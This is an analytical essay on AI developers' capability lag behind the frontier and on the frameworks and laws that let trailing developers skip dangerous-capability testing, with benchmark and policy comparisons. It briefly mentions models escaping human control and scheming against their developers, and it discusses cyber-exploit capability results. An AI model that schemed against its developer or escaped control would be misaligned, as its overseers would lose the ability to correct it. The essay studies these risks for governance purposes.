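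DeepSeek V4 Pro is 14 to 17 points behind Opus 4.6 on the first three tests. On the science and mathematics tests, it is level or slightly ahead, as DeepSeek's own results suggest. But the mathematics tests can hardly show a gap, because all three models solve more than 90% of the problems. A developer that reports mainly tests of this kind can look close to the frontier without being dishonest.

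Whether a test's questions are public probably also affects the measured lag. A developer can accidentally train on public questions it failed to remove from its data, or keep adjusting a model until it does well on well-known tests. CAISI describes PortBench and its version of ARC-AGI-2 as held out and uncontaminated. PortBench and the public SWE-Bench Verified both test software engineering, yet DeepSeek V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 16 points on PortBench and only 5 on SWE-Bench Verified. Open-model developers optimising more heavily for public tests could explain this difference, although the two tests also differ in difficulty.

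The measured lag also probably depends on the length of the task. On short cyber tasks, AISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, a model five months older. But DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older than DeepSeek V4 Pro and hadn't been at the cyber frontier even when it came out. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

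Z.ai's claims for GLM-5.2 followed the same pattern. The company placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and the newer Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but the model scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 60% for the older Opus 4.6.

### Objections to the eight-month figure

CAISI's weighting is open to criticism. It gives equal weight to each of five domains, and to each benchmark within a domain. Cyber and abstract reasoning each have only one of the nine tests in the table. If only those nine count, the cyber and abstract reasoning tests each get a fifth of the weight and PortBench gets a tenth, so the three tests on which DeepSeek V4 Pro does worst make up half of the total. Someone who cares mainly about scientific knowledge could reasonably weight the tests differently and get a much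 shorter lag.

CAISI can reply that it committed to its tests before seeing the results. DeepSeek, by contrast, chose which benchmarks to report. Removing the three hard tests would also leave mostly tests on which every recent model scores near the maximum. The measured lag would then shrink because the remaining tests are too easy to reveal it.

Outsiders also can't check all of the results. PortBench is private, and CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only a subset of the hacking challenges and estimated its results on the rest. Some of this is unavoidable, because a held-out test can't be fully open to inspection. The hacking benchmark is less of a problem than it first appeared, since CAISI listed it as public in July.

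A faulty setup could make an open model look weak. This is a particular concern for private benchmarks, because testers who don't want to send their questions to a Chinese company often use other hosting companies, which sometimes run models badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on hardware it rented, with the developer's recommended settings, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. But CAISI used the same basic agent software for every model, and a developer might get better results from its own model with tools built for it. AISI says its own tests probably underestimate open models slightly for a similar reason.

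CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, and the press release for its first DeepSeek evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, quoted the commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates". This gives some reason to suspect the agency of political bias. But its later results don't always favor American companies. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to use than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, and its estimate of a four-month cyber lag for GLM-5.2 is at the short end of the British range. The private benchmarks run by people with no connection to the US government also point to a lag of eight to ten months.

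A harder objection is that a single ability score may not describe the model. The formula assumes that a better model is better at everything by the same factor. DeepSeek V4 Pro is close to the frontier in mathematics and far from it in hacking, so an average lag of eight months describes neither. CAISI partly addressed this in July by fitting a separate scale for cyber. But its July results include no test of abstract reasoning, one of DeepSeek V4 Pro's weak spots, so the apparent fall in the overall lag from eight months to six may be partly due to the change in tests.

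Eight months is still a better estimate of the lag than two when comparing catastrophic-risk testing. Dangerous-capability tests mostly involve long, unfamiliar tasks, such as breaking into a real network, which are more like the tests on which DeepSeek V4 Pro fell behind. However, none of the nine tests measures whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and good scores on science questions give some reason to think the lag in that area could be shorter.

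The choice of benchmarks affects the adjusted comparisons described earlier. If an analyst counted a developer as near the frontier when its lag was under six months, DeepSeek would be near on its own benchmarks but far on CAISI's. In a group as small as the invented one of 12 companies, moving one company from far to near could change the result substantially.

### Lag at release and lag on an ordinary day

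A lag also depends on the day it is measured. Suppose a trailing developer releases a model every four months, and each new model matches what the leaders had four months earlier. Its lag is four months on release day and grows steadily to almost eight months just before the next release, for an average of six. A lag measured when a model is released will therefore tend to be lower than a daily average, if both use the same rule for ties.

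Timing may explain some of the mixed messages about GLM-5.3. When Z.ai announced the model in August 2026, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) presented it as having almost closed the gap. Two months later, Barry measured a lag of six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the model as matching the best closed models of six to seven months ago. If that means six to seven months before October, those models date from March or April, and the lag was only four or five months when GLM-5.3 was announced.

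Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is strong at building complete cyber exploits by itself, as is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and the paper doesn't say that the two models are equally good, but a gap of about four months between models with the same kind of ability is consistent with Epoch's measurement.

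A short lag can coexist with a large difference in what models can do. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. It completed 17 of the 32 steps of the simulated network attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. On ExploitBench, the benchmark of working attacks on known flaws, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best models reached it on about 20 of the 41 flaws. The institutes gave Kimi K3's overall cyber score a wide margin of error because it was based on ExploitBench alone.

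All these estimates compare a trailing model with past leading models, so they cover only levels that a trailing developer has already reached. The expiry rule depends on how long trailing developers will take to match today's best model, which nobody yet knows. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

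The time lag that corresponds to a given capability gap also depends on how fast the frontier is moving. From spring 2024 to early 2026 the frontier rose by about 15 ECI points a year, so a gap of 8 points meant a lag of a little over six months. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April 2026, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. If the scale hasn't shifted much, that is a rise of 15 points in less than seven months. At that pace, a trailing developer could still be 8 points behind with a lag of only about three and a half months.

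### Open models and trailing developers

Most of these measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is only a rough substitute for comparing developers, because some developers release both. In August 2025 OpenAI, a leading developer, released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, that scored 9 ECI points below GPT-5, the closed model it released two days later. Mistral, xAI, Meta and Alibaba, which have released open-weight models, have also sold access to closed ones. A developer's safety practices may also differ between its open and closed models.

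Comparing the best Chinese model with the best American one gives about the same lag as comparing the best open-weight model with the frontier, because the best open-weight models have mostly been Chinese since mid-2024. Including closed Chinese models doesn't change the lag much. In April 2026, Alibaba released a preview of its closed model Qwen 3.6 Max on the same day that Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6, and the Qwen preview scored slightly lower, at 150.2. But a comparison by country leaves out Mistral and groups Meta and xAI with the leading developers, however far behind they are.

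A developer's lag can be estimated from ECI scores by fitting a line to the frontier's steady rise and finding the date at which the line passes the developer's best score. The table gives the smallest and largest estimated lags, in months, from spring 2024 to February 2026. A negative number means the developer was ahead of the line.

| Developer | Smallest lag | Largest lag |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −1.6 | 5.7 |
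| Google DeepMind | −0.6 | 7.2 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 | 11.9 |
| Alibaba | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| Mistral | 4.6 | 17.8 |
| Meta | 5.0 | 19.5 |

Even the leaders were sometimes more than five months behind the frontier, usually just before a new release. DeepSeek and xAI were at times within two months of it, while Mistral and Meta reached their largest lags at the end of the period. It is therefore safe to describe Mistral as "trailing" in early 2026, but much less safe to describe xAI that way, whose Grok 4 was level with OpenAI's o3 when it came out in July 2025.

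A large lag can also shrink quickly. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, a closed model that scored 155.1 in Epoch AI's figures, just below the 155.3 that Claude Opus 4.6 had scored two months earlier. That release cut Meta's lag from about 19 months to about two, so a classification based on its February position would have been badly wrong by mid-April.

Closed models can also lag behind the frontier. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 134.2 on the October 2025 version of Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's o1-preview, released eight months before it, scored 134.6. A comparison of open and closed models would miss this lag, because Mistral kept the model's weights private, as the leading developers do.

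These figures have the usual weaknesses of a single score. The index may underrate Anthropic in particular, because Claude models tend to do well on a second dimension of performance that a single score can't show. A lag of a month or two between leading developers is too small to be meaningful.

### Models the public can't use

These estimates all measure the lag from the public frontier, or something close to it. Epoch AI notes that its estimates may understate the true gap because leading developers don't always release their most capable models, for safety, business or competitive reasons.

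Mythos Preview gives an idea of how much larger the lag is when models with restricted access are counted. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, it gave access only to selected defenders of important software, as Fasano and colleagues describe. CAISI tested it and included the results in its July report. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57%, the best publicly available model in the report, GPT-5.5, scored 41%, and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. GLM-5.2 was thus 20 points behind GPT-5.5 and 36 points behind Mythos Preview.

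On other tests the restricted model made little difference. GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview on the hacking challenges, 71% to 66%, and was only two points lower on PortBench. The size of the hidden gap therefore depends on the capability, like that of the public one. A developer's internal models may be ahead of even the restricted ones that outsiders get to test.

Unreleased models also make it harder to explain why some developers test and others don't. A leading developer may run dangerous-capability tests because of an internal model that nobody outside the company has seen. An analyst who knows only its public models would then think it tested earlier than its capabilities required, and might credit its ties to the safety community. To avoid that mistake, the analyst needs to know what the developer's strongest model could do on the day of the test, but companies seldom publish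 that for unreleased models.

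## Written rules that let trailing developers test less

A lag of six or eight months may or may not be a good reason to test less, and several organisations have put their answers in writing. METR has drafted a model policy for developers behind the frontier, AI companies have set out when their own models need fuller tests, and the European Union and California have adopted rules that apply only to some developers. These rules are not neutral, since companies wrote some of them and commented on drafts of others, but they are a better guide to when a lag justifies less testing than the word of a developer that wants to test less.

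### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

Under METR's template for "pre-frontier" developers, a company can treat its model as safe from catastrophic risk, without running any expensive tests, as long as it meets three conditions:

- The model is below a general capability threshold. It has to score under a set figure on every one of several ordinary benchmarks, in areas such as general knowledge, mathematics and programming.
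- The model is below the "pre-hazard" thresholds, which work the same way but use cheap benchmarks related to biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.
- The company has not specially trained the model on biological data, such as genetic sequences.

METR leaves the figures blank for each company to fill in, but suggests keeping them below the scores of the best models of early 2024. It also lists reference scores. On ProtocolQA, the part of LAB-Bench about laboratory procedures, human experts score 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73% and the older GPT-4o 57%. METR advises staying well below both the experts and the reference models, so a company would have to pick a figure under 57%.

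The pre-hazard benchmarks are meant to identify a model that is mediocre overall but unusually good at something dangerous. The biology condition covers a case those benchmarks could miss, because a model trained on DNA or protein sequences might help design a dangerous organism and still do badly on written questions about lab work.

If any of the conditions fails, the company must immediately switch to full testing, which includes in-depth tests such as uplift trials. It must repeat these tests at least every six months, and whenever a new model uses four times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) as the last one tested. It must also halt development if it can't put the necessary protections in place.

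A company that only started designing those tests on the day it crossed a threshold would be late, because of the lead time described earlier. METR deals with this by having the company forecast, while still below the thresholds, how much more computing power would take it over them. The company also shares its scores and forecasts with an outside auditor every three to six months.

Even after the switch, a developer can sometimes skip a test by citing someone else's. If testers have shown that one model lacks a capability, a generally weaker model probably lacks it too. This is a sensible way to save money, but it works only if testers cleared the stronger model. Some developers could not rule out a biological danger in their 2025 models, so being weaker than one of those models does not show that a model is free of that danger. A trailing developer has to show that its model is weaker than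 one that testers did clear, which probably means an older one.

General capability is also an imperfect guide to any particular danger. A model that is weak in mathematics but strong in hacking, the opposite of DeepSeek V4 Pro's profile, could look harmless in a comparison of general scores.

CAISI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro is level with a leading model of 2025, so DeepSeek could not claim pre-frontier status with thresholds near the early-2024 level METR suggests. But METR gives that date only as an example, and a company can revise its own thresholds as long as it publishes the change. Anyone checking a claim to be "pre-frontier" therefore needs to know which year's frontier the company is using.

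### When companies' own frameworks call for fuller tests

Actual safety frameworks vary more. METR found that nine of the twelve published by December 2025 included something about how often to test, but the companies use quite different events to decide when a model needs closer evaluation.

| Policy | What leads to fuller testing | Fixed or moving? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's template | Reaching any of the set benchmark scores, or special training on biological data | Fixed, unless the company edits the scores |
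| Magic | Scoring above 50% on LiveCodeBench | Fixed, though the questions change |
| G42 | Failing to score below an outside model that testers have cleared | Moves when testers clear a stronger model |
| Naver | Three months passing, or a sixfold increase in performance | Depends on the calendar and Naver's own progress |
| Microsoft | Showing frontier capabilities on general benchmarks | Moves with the frontier |
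| Amazon | Counting as a "frontier model" | Probably moves with the frontier |

Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, has the simplest trigger. Its *AGI Readiness Policy* commits it to running a full set of dangerous-capability tests once a model scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. If the tests aren't ready by then, Magic has to stop developing the model until they are. METR's template lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of mid-2024, at 48.8% on the same benchmark, so Magic could put off the tests until it had roughly caught up with that model. LiveCodeBench regularly adds new problems, and if these are harder, the 50% threshold becomes harder to reach.

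G42's rule resembles METR's comparison between models. The company starts with benchmarks that are easy to run, and if its model does worse than an outside model that is definitely below a threshold, G42 presumes that its own is below it too. If the benchmark results are inconclusive, it runs in-depth tests. Naver aims to evaluate its systems every three months regardless of how they rank, and sooner if performance has grown sixfold, using computing power as a rough indicator. The written schedule is demanding, but METR did not find capability thresholds in Naver's framework, so it is unclear which results would require the company to act.

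Microsoft runs general benchmarks on its most advanced models, in areas such as reasoning and software engineering, and assesses any model that shows frontier capabilities more deeply. Amazon tests its frontier models during training and before release. Neither company gives a score at which a model becomes "frontier". The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which both companies signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul, define frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. If the companies apply that definition, the capability level that triggers this testing rises whenever another developer releases a better model.

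### Why a moving trigger can excuse a developer indefinitely

Suppose a company tests a model thoroughly only if the model comes within 5 ECI points of the frontier. If the frontier rises by 15 points a year, as it did from 2024 to early 2026, and the company stays eight months behind, its best model is always 10 points below the frontier and the company never has to run the tests.

Now suppose that models become dangerous at a score of 150, and that the trailing company reaches 150 eight months after the leader. Two years after the leader reached 150, the frontier is at 180 and the trailing company is at 170. The trailing company is 20 points past the dangerous level, but it is still excused from testing because it is 10 points behind the frontier. A fixed trigger at 150, or at 145 to leave some margin, would have required it to start testing at least 16 months earlier.

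More generally, if the frontier rises by g points a month and the lag is L months, the gap is g × L points. A company that tests only when its models are within m points of the frontier won't test while g × L is larger than m. Faster progress widens the gap. If the frontier rose by 25 points a year, the same eight-month lag would be a gap of almost 17 points, and the company would appear further from needing tests just when its own models were improving fastest.

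G42's trigger also moves but doesn't have this flaw. The trigger rises only when testers have examined a stronger model and found it below the threshold. If the leaders' new models cross the threshold, the trigger stays where it was, and the trailing developer eventually reaches it.

There are good reasons to revise a threshold when there is evidence that the danger has changed, but they don't justify a threshold that rises automatically whenever a competitor releases a better model. Fixed thresholds go out of date. A score that picked out a handful of models in 2024 may pick out nearly all of them two years later, including many that nobody is worried about. The danger attached to a given capability can also fall, for example if defenders use stronger models to find and repair the flaws that weaker models can exploit.

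### The EU's rule for "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's AI Act has both kinds of trigger. It imposes safety duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs to this group, whatever its capabilities. But the Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer over the compute threshold might therefore argue that its model is too far behind to count.

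The experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which describes one way to comply, would partly welcome this. They assumed the chapter would cover only about five to 15 companies, and were worried about estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. Among other things, they asked the Commission to raise the limit or give developers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption. If the Commission judged those challenges using only the relative definition, it would create the same permanent excuse as in the example above.

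Developers that remain covered can still get lighter treatment. The chapter is part of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Code is voluntary, but regulators presume that companies following it comply with the Act, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. Under the Code, a company can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for a particular risk.

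The reference model must meet three conditions. Its developer must have taken it through the full risk assessment, judged the risks acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office, unless the model was already on the market when the Commission published the Code in July 2025. The company making the comparison must know enough about the model's design, capabilities and safeguards. There must be no other good reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

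The new model then has to pass three checks. The company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause the harm in question. The model must score no higher than the reference model on every relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from negligible differences. The company must also have no other reason, such as weaker safeguards, to expect a material increase in risk. It has to allow a wide enough safety margin, because the benchmarks are imprecise and information about the reference model may be incomplete.

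A model that passes spares its developer some of the most burdensome duties:

- The developer doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators before release, or give them free access afterwards.
- It doesn't have to update its report to the AI Office every six months, provided that the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified.
- It doesn't have to publish a summary of the report. If all its models qualify, it doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety framework either.

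The company still has to assess the model's risks before release, though it can reuse any earlier work that still applies. It must also send the AI Office a report that justifies both the choice of reference model and the claim that the new model is no riskier. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy written to fit the Code, illustrates the routine work that would remain. The developer would run quick, possibly automated tests each time effective compute doubled, after each later stage of training, and before giving the model new tools. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do all the work it had skipped.

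This is a much narrower excuse than "our model is behind", partly because a trailing developer can seldom use the leaders' models as its reference. Under the Code, a company counts as knowing enough about a model if the model is its own or if it has all the information a full assessment would need, including the trained parameters. That rules out the current Claude, GPT and Gemini models for almost everyone except their makers. An open-weight model might qualify if enough else is known about it. In practice the rule is most useful to a company that releases several models of different sizes, and a speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, explains it the same way.

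The rule also lets a model released before July 2025 serve as a reference even if nobody tested it properly, as long as there is no particular reason to think it dangerous. A developer could therefore justify not testing a new model by comparing it with one that was never properly tested. The damage is limited, because a developer can do this only for models no more capable than those of mid-2025.

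A separate clause exempts companies from the Code's security duties, which are meant to prevent model theft, if the model is less capable than at least one open-weight model. Here the comparison with other developers makes sense, because there is little point in guarding a model against theft when anyone can download a better one.

The rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Some trailing models were therefore under no enforceable duty for part of the period compared.

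### Who escapes California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, sorts developers by computing power and revenue. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

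Only the large developers must write, publish and follow a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A company above the compute limit but not the revenue limit has lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about each new model and reporting serious safety incidents. A company below the compute limit has none of these duties, whatever its revenue.

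The revenue limit therefore exempts start-ups that have raised a lot of money but sell little. Such a company could train one of the world's strongest models before it had any product, and would not have to publish a framework. Revenue has no obvious connection with what a model can do, though lawmakers may want to protect small companies from paperwork.

The compute limit leaves out more of the developers that matter here. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the parameters a model uses per token (a word or piece of a word) times the number of tokens it was trained on. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of California's limit and a third of the EU's. Yet DeepSeek V3 was less than ten months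 behind the frontier on one of the indexes described earlier.

The capability that a fixed amount of computing power can produce also rises as methods improve. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year. Matching a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train would then take 10^26 a year later and about 3.3 × 10^25 the year after that. A developer two years behind could match a model that the law covered and still stay well under the limit. This is a slower version of the problem with moving triggers. The law does provide for the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027.

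SB 53 also differs from METR's template in that a developer can escape the main duties without showing that its model is weak. It only has to be small or use relatively little computing power.

### "A weaker model adds nothing"

Almost any trailing developer could use marginal risk to justify not testing its model, by arguing that testing is a waste of money if the model adds no risk beyond that of the stronger models already available.

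Companies already accept part of this reasoning. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 took competitors' models into account when assessing risk: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Most of the clauses concern safeguards rather than tests. OpenAI's would let it relax its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm this rigorously, publicly acknowledge that it was relaxing its safeguards, and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and it would still have to stay more protective than the competitor. Such clauses matter for testing because a company that expects to need no safeguards has little reason to find out how dangerous its model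 is.

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, went furthest. Under it, a model reached the "critical" level only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". If two equally capable models are available, neither is strictly necessary. A trailing developer's model, which always has a stronger rival, could therefore hardly ever reach the critical level.

A trailing model can add risk if the leader's model has safeguards that it lacks. Suppose that 1,000 people a year attempt some attack, and that the leader's model would enable 100 of them to succeed if it had no safeguards. Its safeguards stop 95% of these, which leaves five. The trailing model is half as useful, so it would enable 50 to succeed, and it has no working safeguards to stop them. If the attackers switch to it, there are 50 successful attacks a year instead of five.

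In symbols, the trailing model adds

a_T(1 − s_T) − a_L(1 − s_L)

successful attacks, or none if the result is negative. Here a is the number of attackers that a model would enable to succeed without safeguards, s is the share of them that its safeguards stop, and T and L stand for the trailing and the leading model. If the leader's model has no safeguards either, the result is 50 − 100, and the trailing model really does add nothing. So the argument turns on the leader's safeguards at least as much as on its capabilities, and it becomes weaker as leaders protect their models better. When OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, it lowered the amount of help that ordinary attackers could get from the frontier, and thereby raised the amount that a less guarded trailing model could add.

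A trailing developer can make a better version of the argument by comparing its model with the strongest *unprotected* model instead of with the frontier. Once one developer has released an open-weight model that would enable 50 successful attacks, no one can take it back, and another developer's model that would enable 40 adds none in this calculation. This is a fair defence for a mid-ranking developer, but it doesn't work for the one with the best open-weight model, which has recently been a Chinese developer that publishes little testing.

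Even in this form, the argument assumes that attackers know about the more dangerous model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two assumptions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. An attacker might stick with a model that is famous or easy to run, even though a more helpful one exists. The argument also covers only misuse. If each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping human control, having both nearly doubles the chance of an escape, regardless of which model is more capable.

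### The choice of baseline

The disagreement over marginal risk is about what a model's risk should be compared with. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen distinguish a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers don't consistently specify which baseline they use.

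The choice of baseline can make a large difference. Suppose each new model makes a certain kind of attack 5% more likely than the most dangerous model before it did. Against a post-AI baseline, every release looks like a small increase. But after ten releases the risk is 63% higher than at the start (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), and only a pre-AI baseline would show this. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers disclose their baseline and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review of the field, shows that developers still use different baselines. Some compare with human performance, some with earlier states of the world, and others with their own previous model or a competitor's.

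Sometimes one company uses both kinds of baseline. OpenAI defines its High threshold for biology by how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. A trailing model therefore crosses the threshold at the same level of capability as a leading one, however many better models exist. But the clause on competitors described above would let OpenAI take newer models into account when deciding how to respond when a model crosses the threshold. Microsoft uses the newer baseline in the assessment itself, by considering how much a model adds to existing tools, including current open-weight models.

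Some comparison with existing tools is unavoidable, because a model isn't dangerous just for repeating what is in any library. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) reasonably reserves safety frameworks for risks where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". But it is a mistake to include other AI models in the baseline without limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) discusses extending the baseline even to models that competitors have yet to release. A trailing developer could then excuse itself by pointing to a model that doesn't exist yet, and each company might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

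A pre-AI baseline is better for comparing developers because it assigns the same risk to two equally capable models. A post-AI baseline assigns a lower risk to whichever model came out later, so an analyst who used it would be accepting the fact that a developer is behind as a reason not to test.

### The cheap tests that remain

The more carefully worded rules, except SB 53, require a developer to show that it is behind. METR's template and G42's framework excuse it from in-depth tests only after it has run less intensive ones. Microsoft screens its most advanced models with general benchmarks before deciding which need further testing. Under the EU Code, a company needs benchmark results before it can go without outside evaluators. Even to make the marginal-risk argument, a developer must know roughly what its own model can do and how well protected the alternatives are, and Williams and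 colleagues point out that information about competitors is often hard to get.

Most trailing developers already publish part of what these rules require. DeepSeek and Z.ai release scores in mathematics, science and programming to advertise their models, and those scores would suffice for a general capability threshold. The pre-hazard tests are missing, particularly those for biology and cyberattacks. Such tests are easy to obtain. LAB-Bench is public, and a developer can run a set of multiple-choice questions automatically, at a tiny fraction of the cost of an uplift trial.

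This is a fairer standard for comparing developers than the full reports of Anthropic or OpenAI. A trailing developer does what METR would expect if it publishes low scores on a few dangerous-capability benchmarks and explains why it did no further testing. A developer that publishes no such scores falls short of that standard, unless it has sent them to a regulator in confidence, as the EU Code allows.

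## What scorecards of developers show once capability is taken into account

Few trailing developers publicly meet even this modest standard, judging by the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, the scorecard mentioned at the start. The Index's grades closely track capability. They also rise with ties to the safety community, and hardly any of the nine companies has a strong model without strong ties, or strong ties without a strong model.

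### How the Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. It used material available by June 3, 2026, and answers to a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey; xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each covering only the domains in their own field. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains for an overall score.

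The institute grades every company on the same absolute scales, whatever its size or location, and describes no adjustment for capability. The grades are useful for judging how thoroughly a company tests but less helpful for explaining why, because a low grade could reflect weak ties, a weak model with little for tests to find, or both.

Capability did affect which companies got into the Index. The institute looked for developers of the most capable models, using rankings from Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, on April 11, 2026. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten that day, but the institute kept it for one more edition because it was still investing heavily in advanced AI. (DeepSeek released V4 less than two weeks later.)

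Choosing companies this way leaves out most trailing developers, which causes the selection effects described earlier. It also leaves out some that aren't very far behind. Moonshot isn't in the Index, although its Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the ECI, higher than the Z.ai model that the reviewers graded.

### What the nine companies reported

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment. Meta got a D+ and xAI got a D-. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F.

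These grades draw on six indicators, two of which barely distinguish the companies. The institute found no independent review of any company's own safety evaluations and no uplift trial on any of the nine models, though Anthropic had run them on the previous Claude model, Opus 4.6. The grades differ mainly because of the other four indicators: dangerous-capability tests, elicitation, outside testing before release, and rewards for finding flaws.

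The evidence on dangerous-capability tests covers five areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming (a model secretly working against its developer) and manipulation of people.

Anthropic reported on all five for Claude Opus 4.7. Nine biology experts and two chemistry experts tested how much the model could help with known weapons, and other tests covered virology tasks and ways of getting dangerous DNA orders past screening. Anthropic wasn't sure whether the model had crossed its threshold for known weapons, so it called for protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It concluded the model was below the threshold for new kinds of weapons.

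For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported on every area except manipulation. Its tests included 350 unpublished questions on virology problems, 15 simulated computer networks and 41 real bugs from its own research experiments. The company rated the model High for biology and cybersecurity and below High for AI self-improvement.

Google DeepMind covered all five areas for Gemini 3.1 Pro, including a study of whether the model could change people's beliefs, but some details come from its report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but not the critical level above it.

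Meta's report on Muse Spark is also detailed. Meta couldn't rule out that the model would contribute substantially to a chemical or biological attack if released without safeguards, so it rated the unprotected model "high risk". It judged the remaining risk with safeguards to be moderate or lower. Meta also tested cyber skills, AI research and signs of misalignment, but the institute found no manipulation tests.

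xAI's entry for Grok 4.1 is much thinner. The company reported scores on sets of biology and chemistry questions, two cyber benchmarks, and tests of deception and sycophancy. It compared the scores with those of other models but didn't assign Grok 4.1 a risk level, and it reported nothing on automated AI research.

A count of areas would not show this difference. The institute treats xAI's deception and sycophancy tests as covering both scheming and manipulation, so xAI reported on four of the five areas, the same number as OpenAI and Meta. The companies differ in the depth of their tests and in what they did with the results.

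The institute found nothing in any of the five areas for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. Z.ai's entry is almost as empty, but the company answered the survey and said it had commissioned no outside testing before release. That answer is better evidence of not testing than the other three companies' silence, although it doesn't rule out tests by Z.ai's own staff.

### When a benchmark score counts as a test

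Z.ai did publish one relevant number in its technical report on GLM-5, the model's score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a public benchmark of finding flaws in real software. The Future of Life Institute noted the score but classed it as unrelated to risk assessment. It lists Anthropic's result for Claude Opus 4.7 on the same benchmark among Anthropic's tests for cyber risk.

A scorecard could reasonably treat a benchmark run for advertising differently from one run to assess risk. A company that runs a benchmark to advertise a model's coding ability may not try hard to draw out its dangerous abilities, and may have no plan for what to do if the score is high. Anthropic combined CyberGym with other tests, including attempts to build working attacks on the Firefox browser, and used the results to judge its model's overall cyber risk.

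But the same reasoning would cast doubt on xAI's cyber tests. Both are public benchmarks, and xAI has no clear procedure for acting on a high score. The main difference is that xAI presented its scores as evidence about risk, while Z.ai presented its score as evidence of ability.

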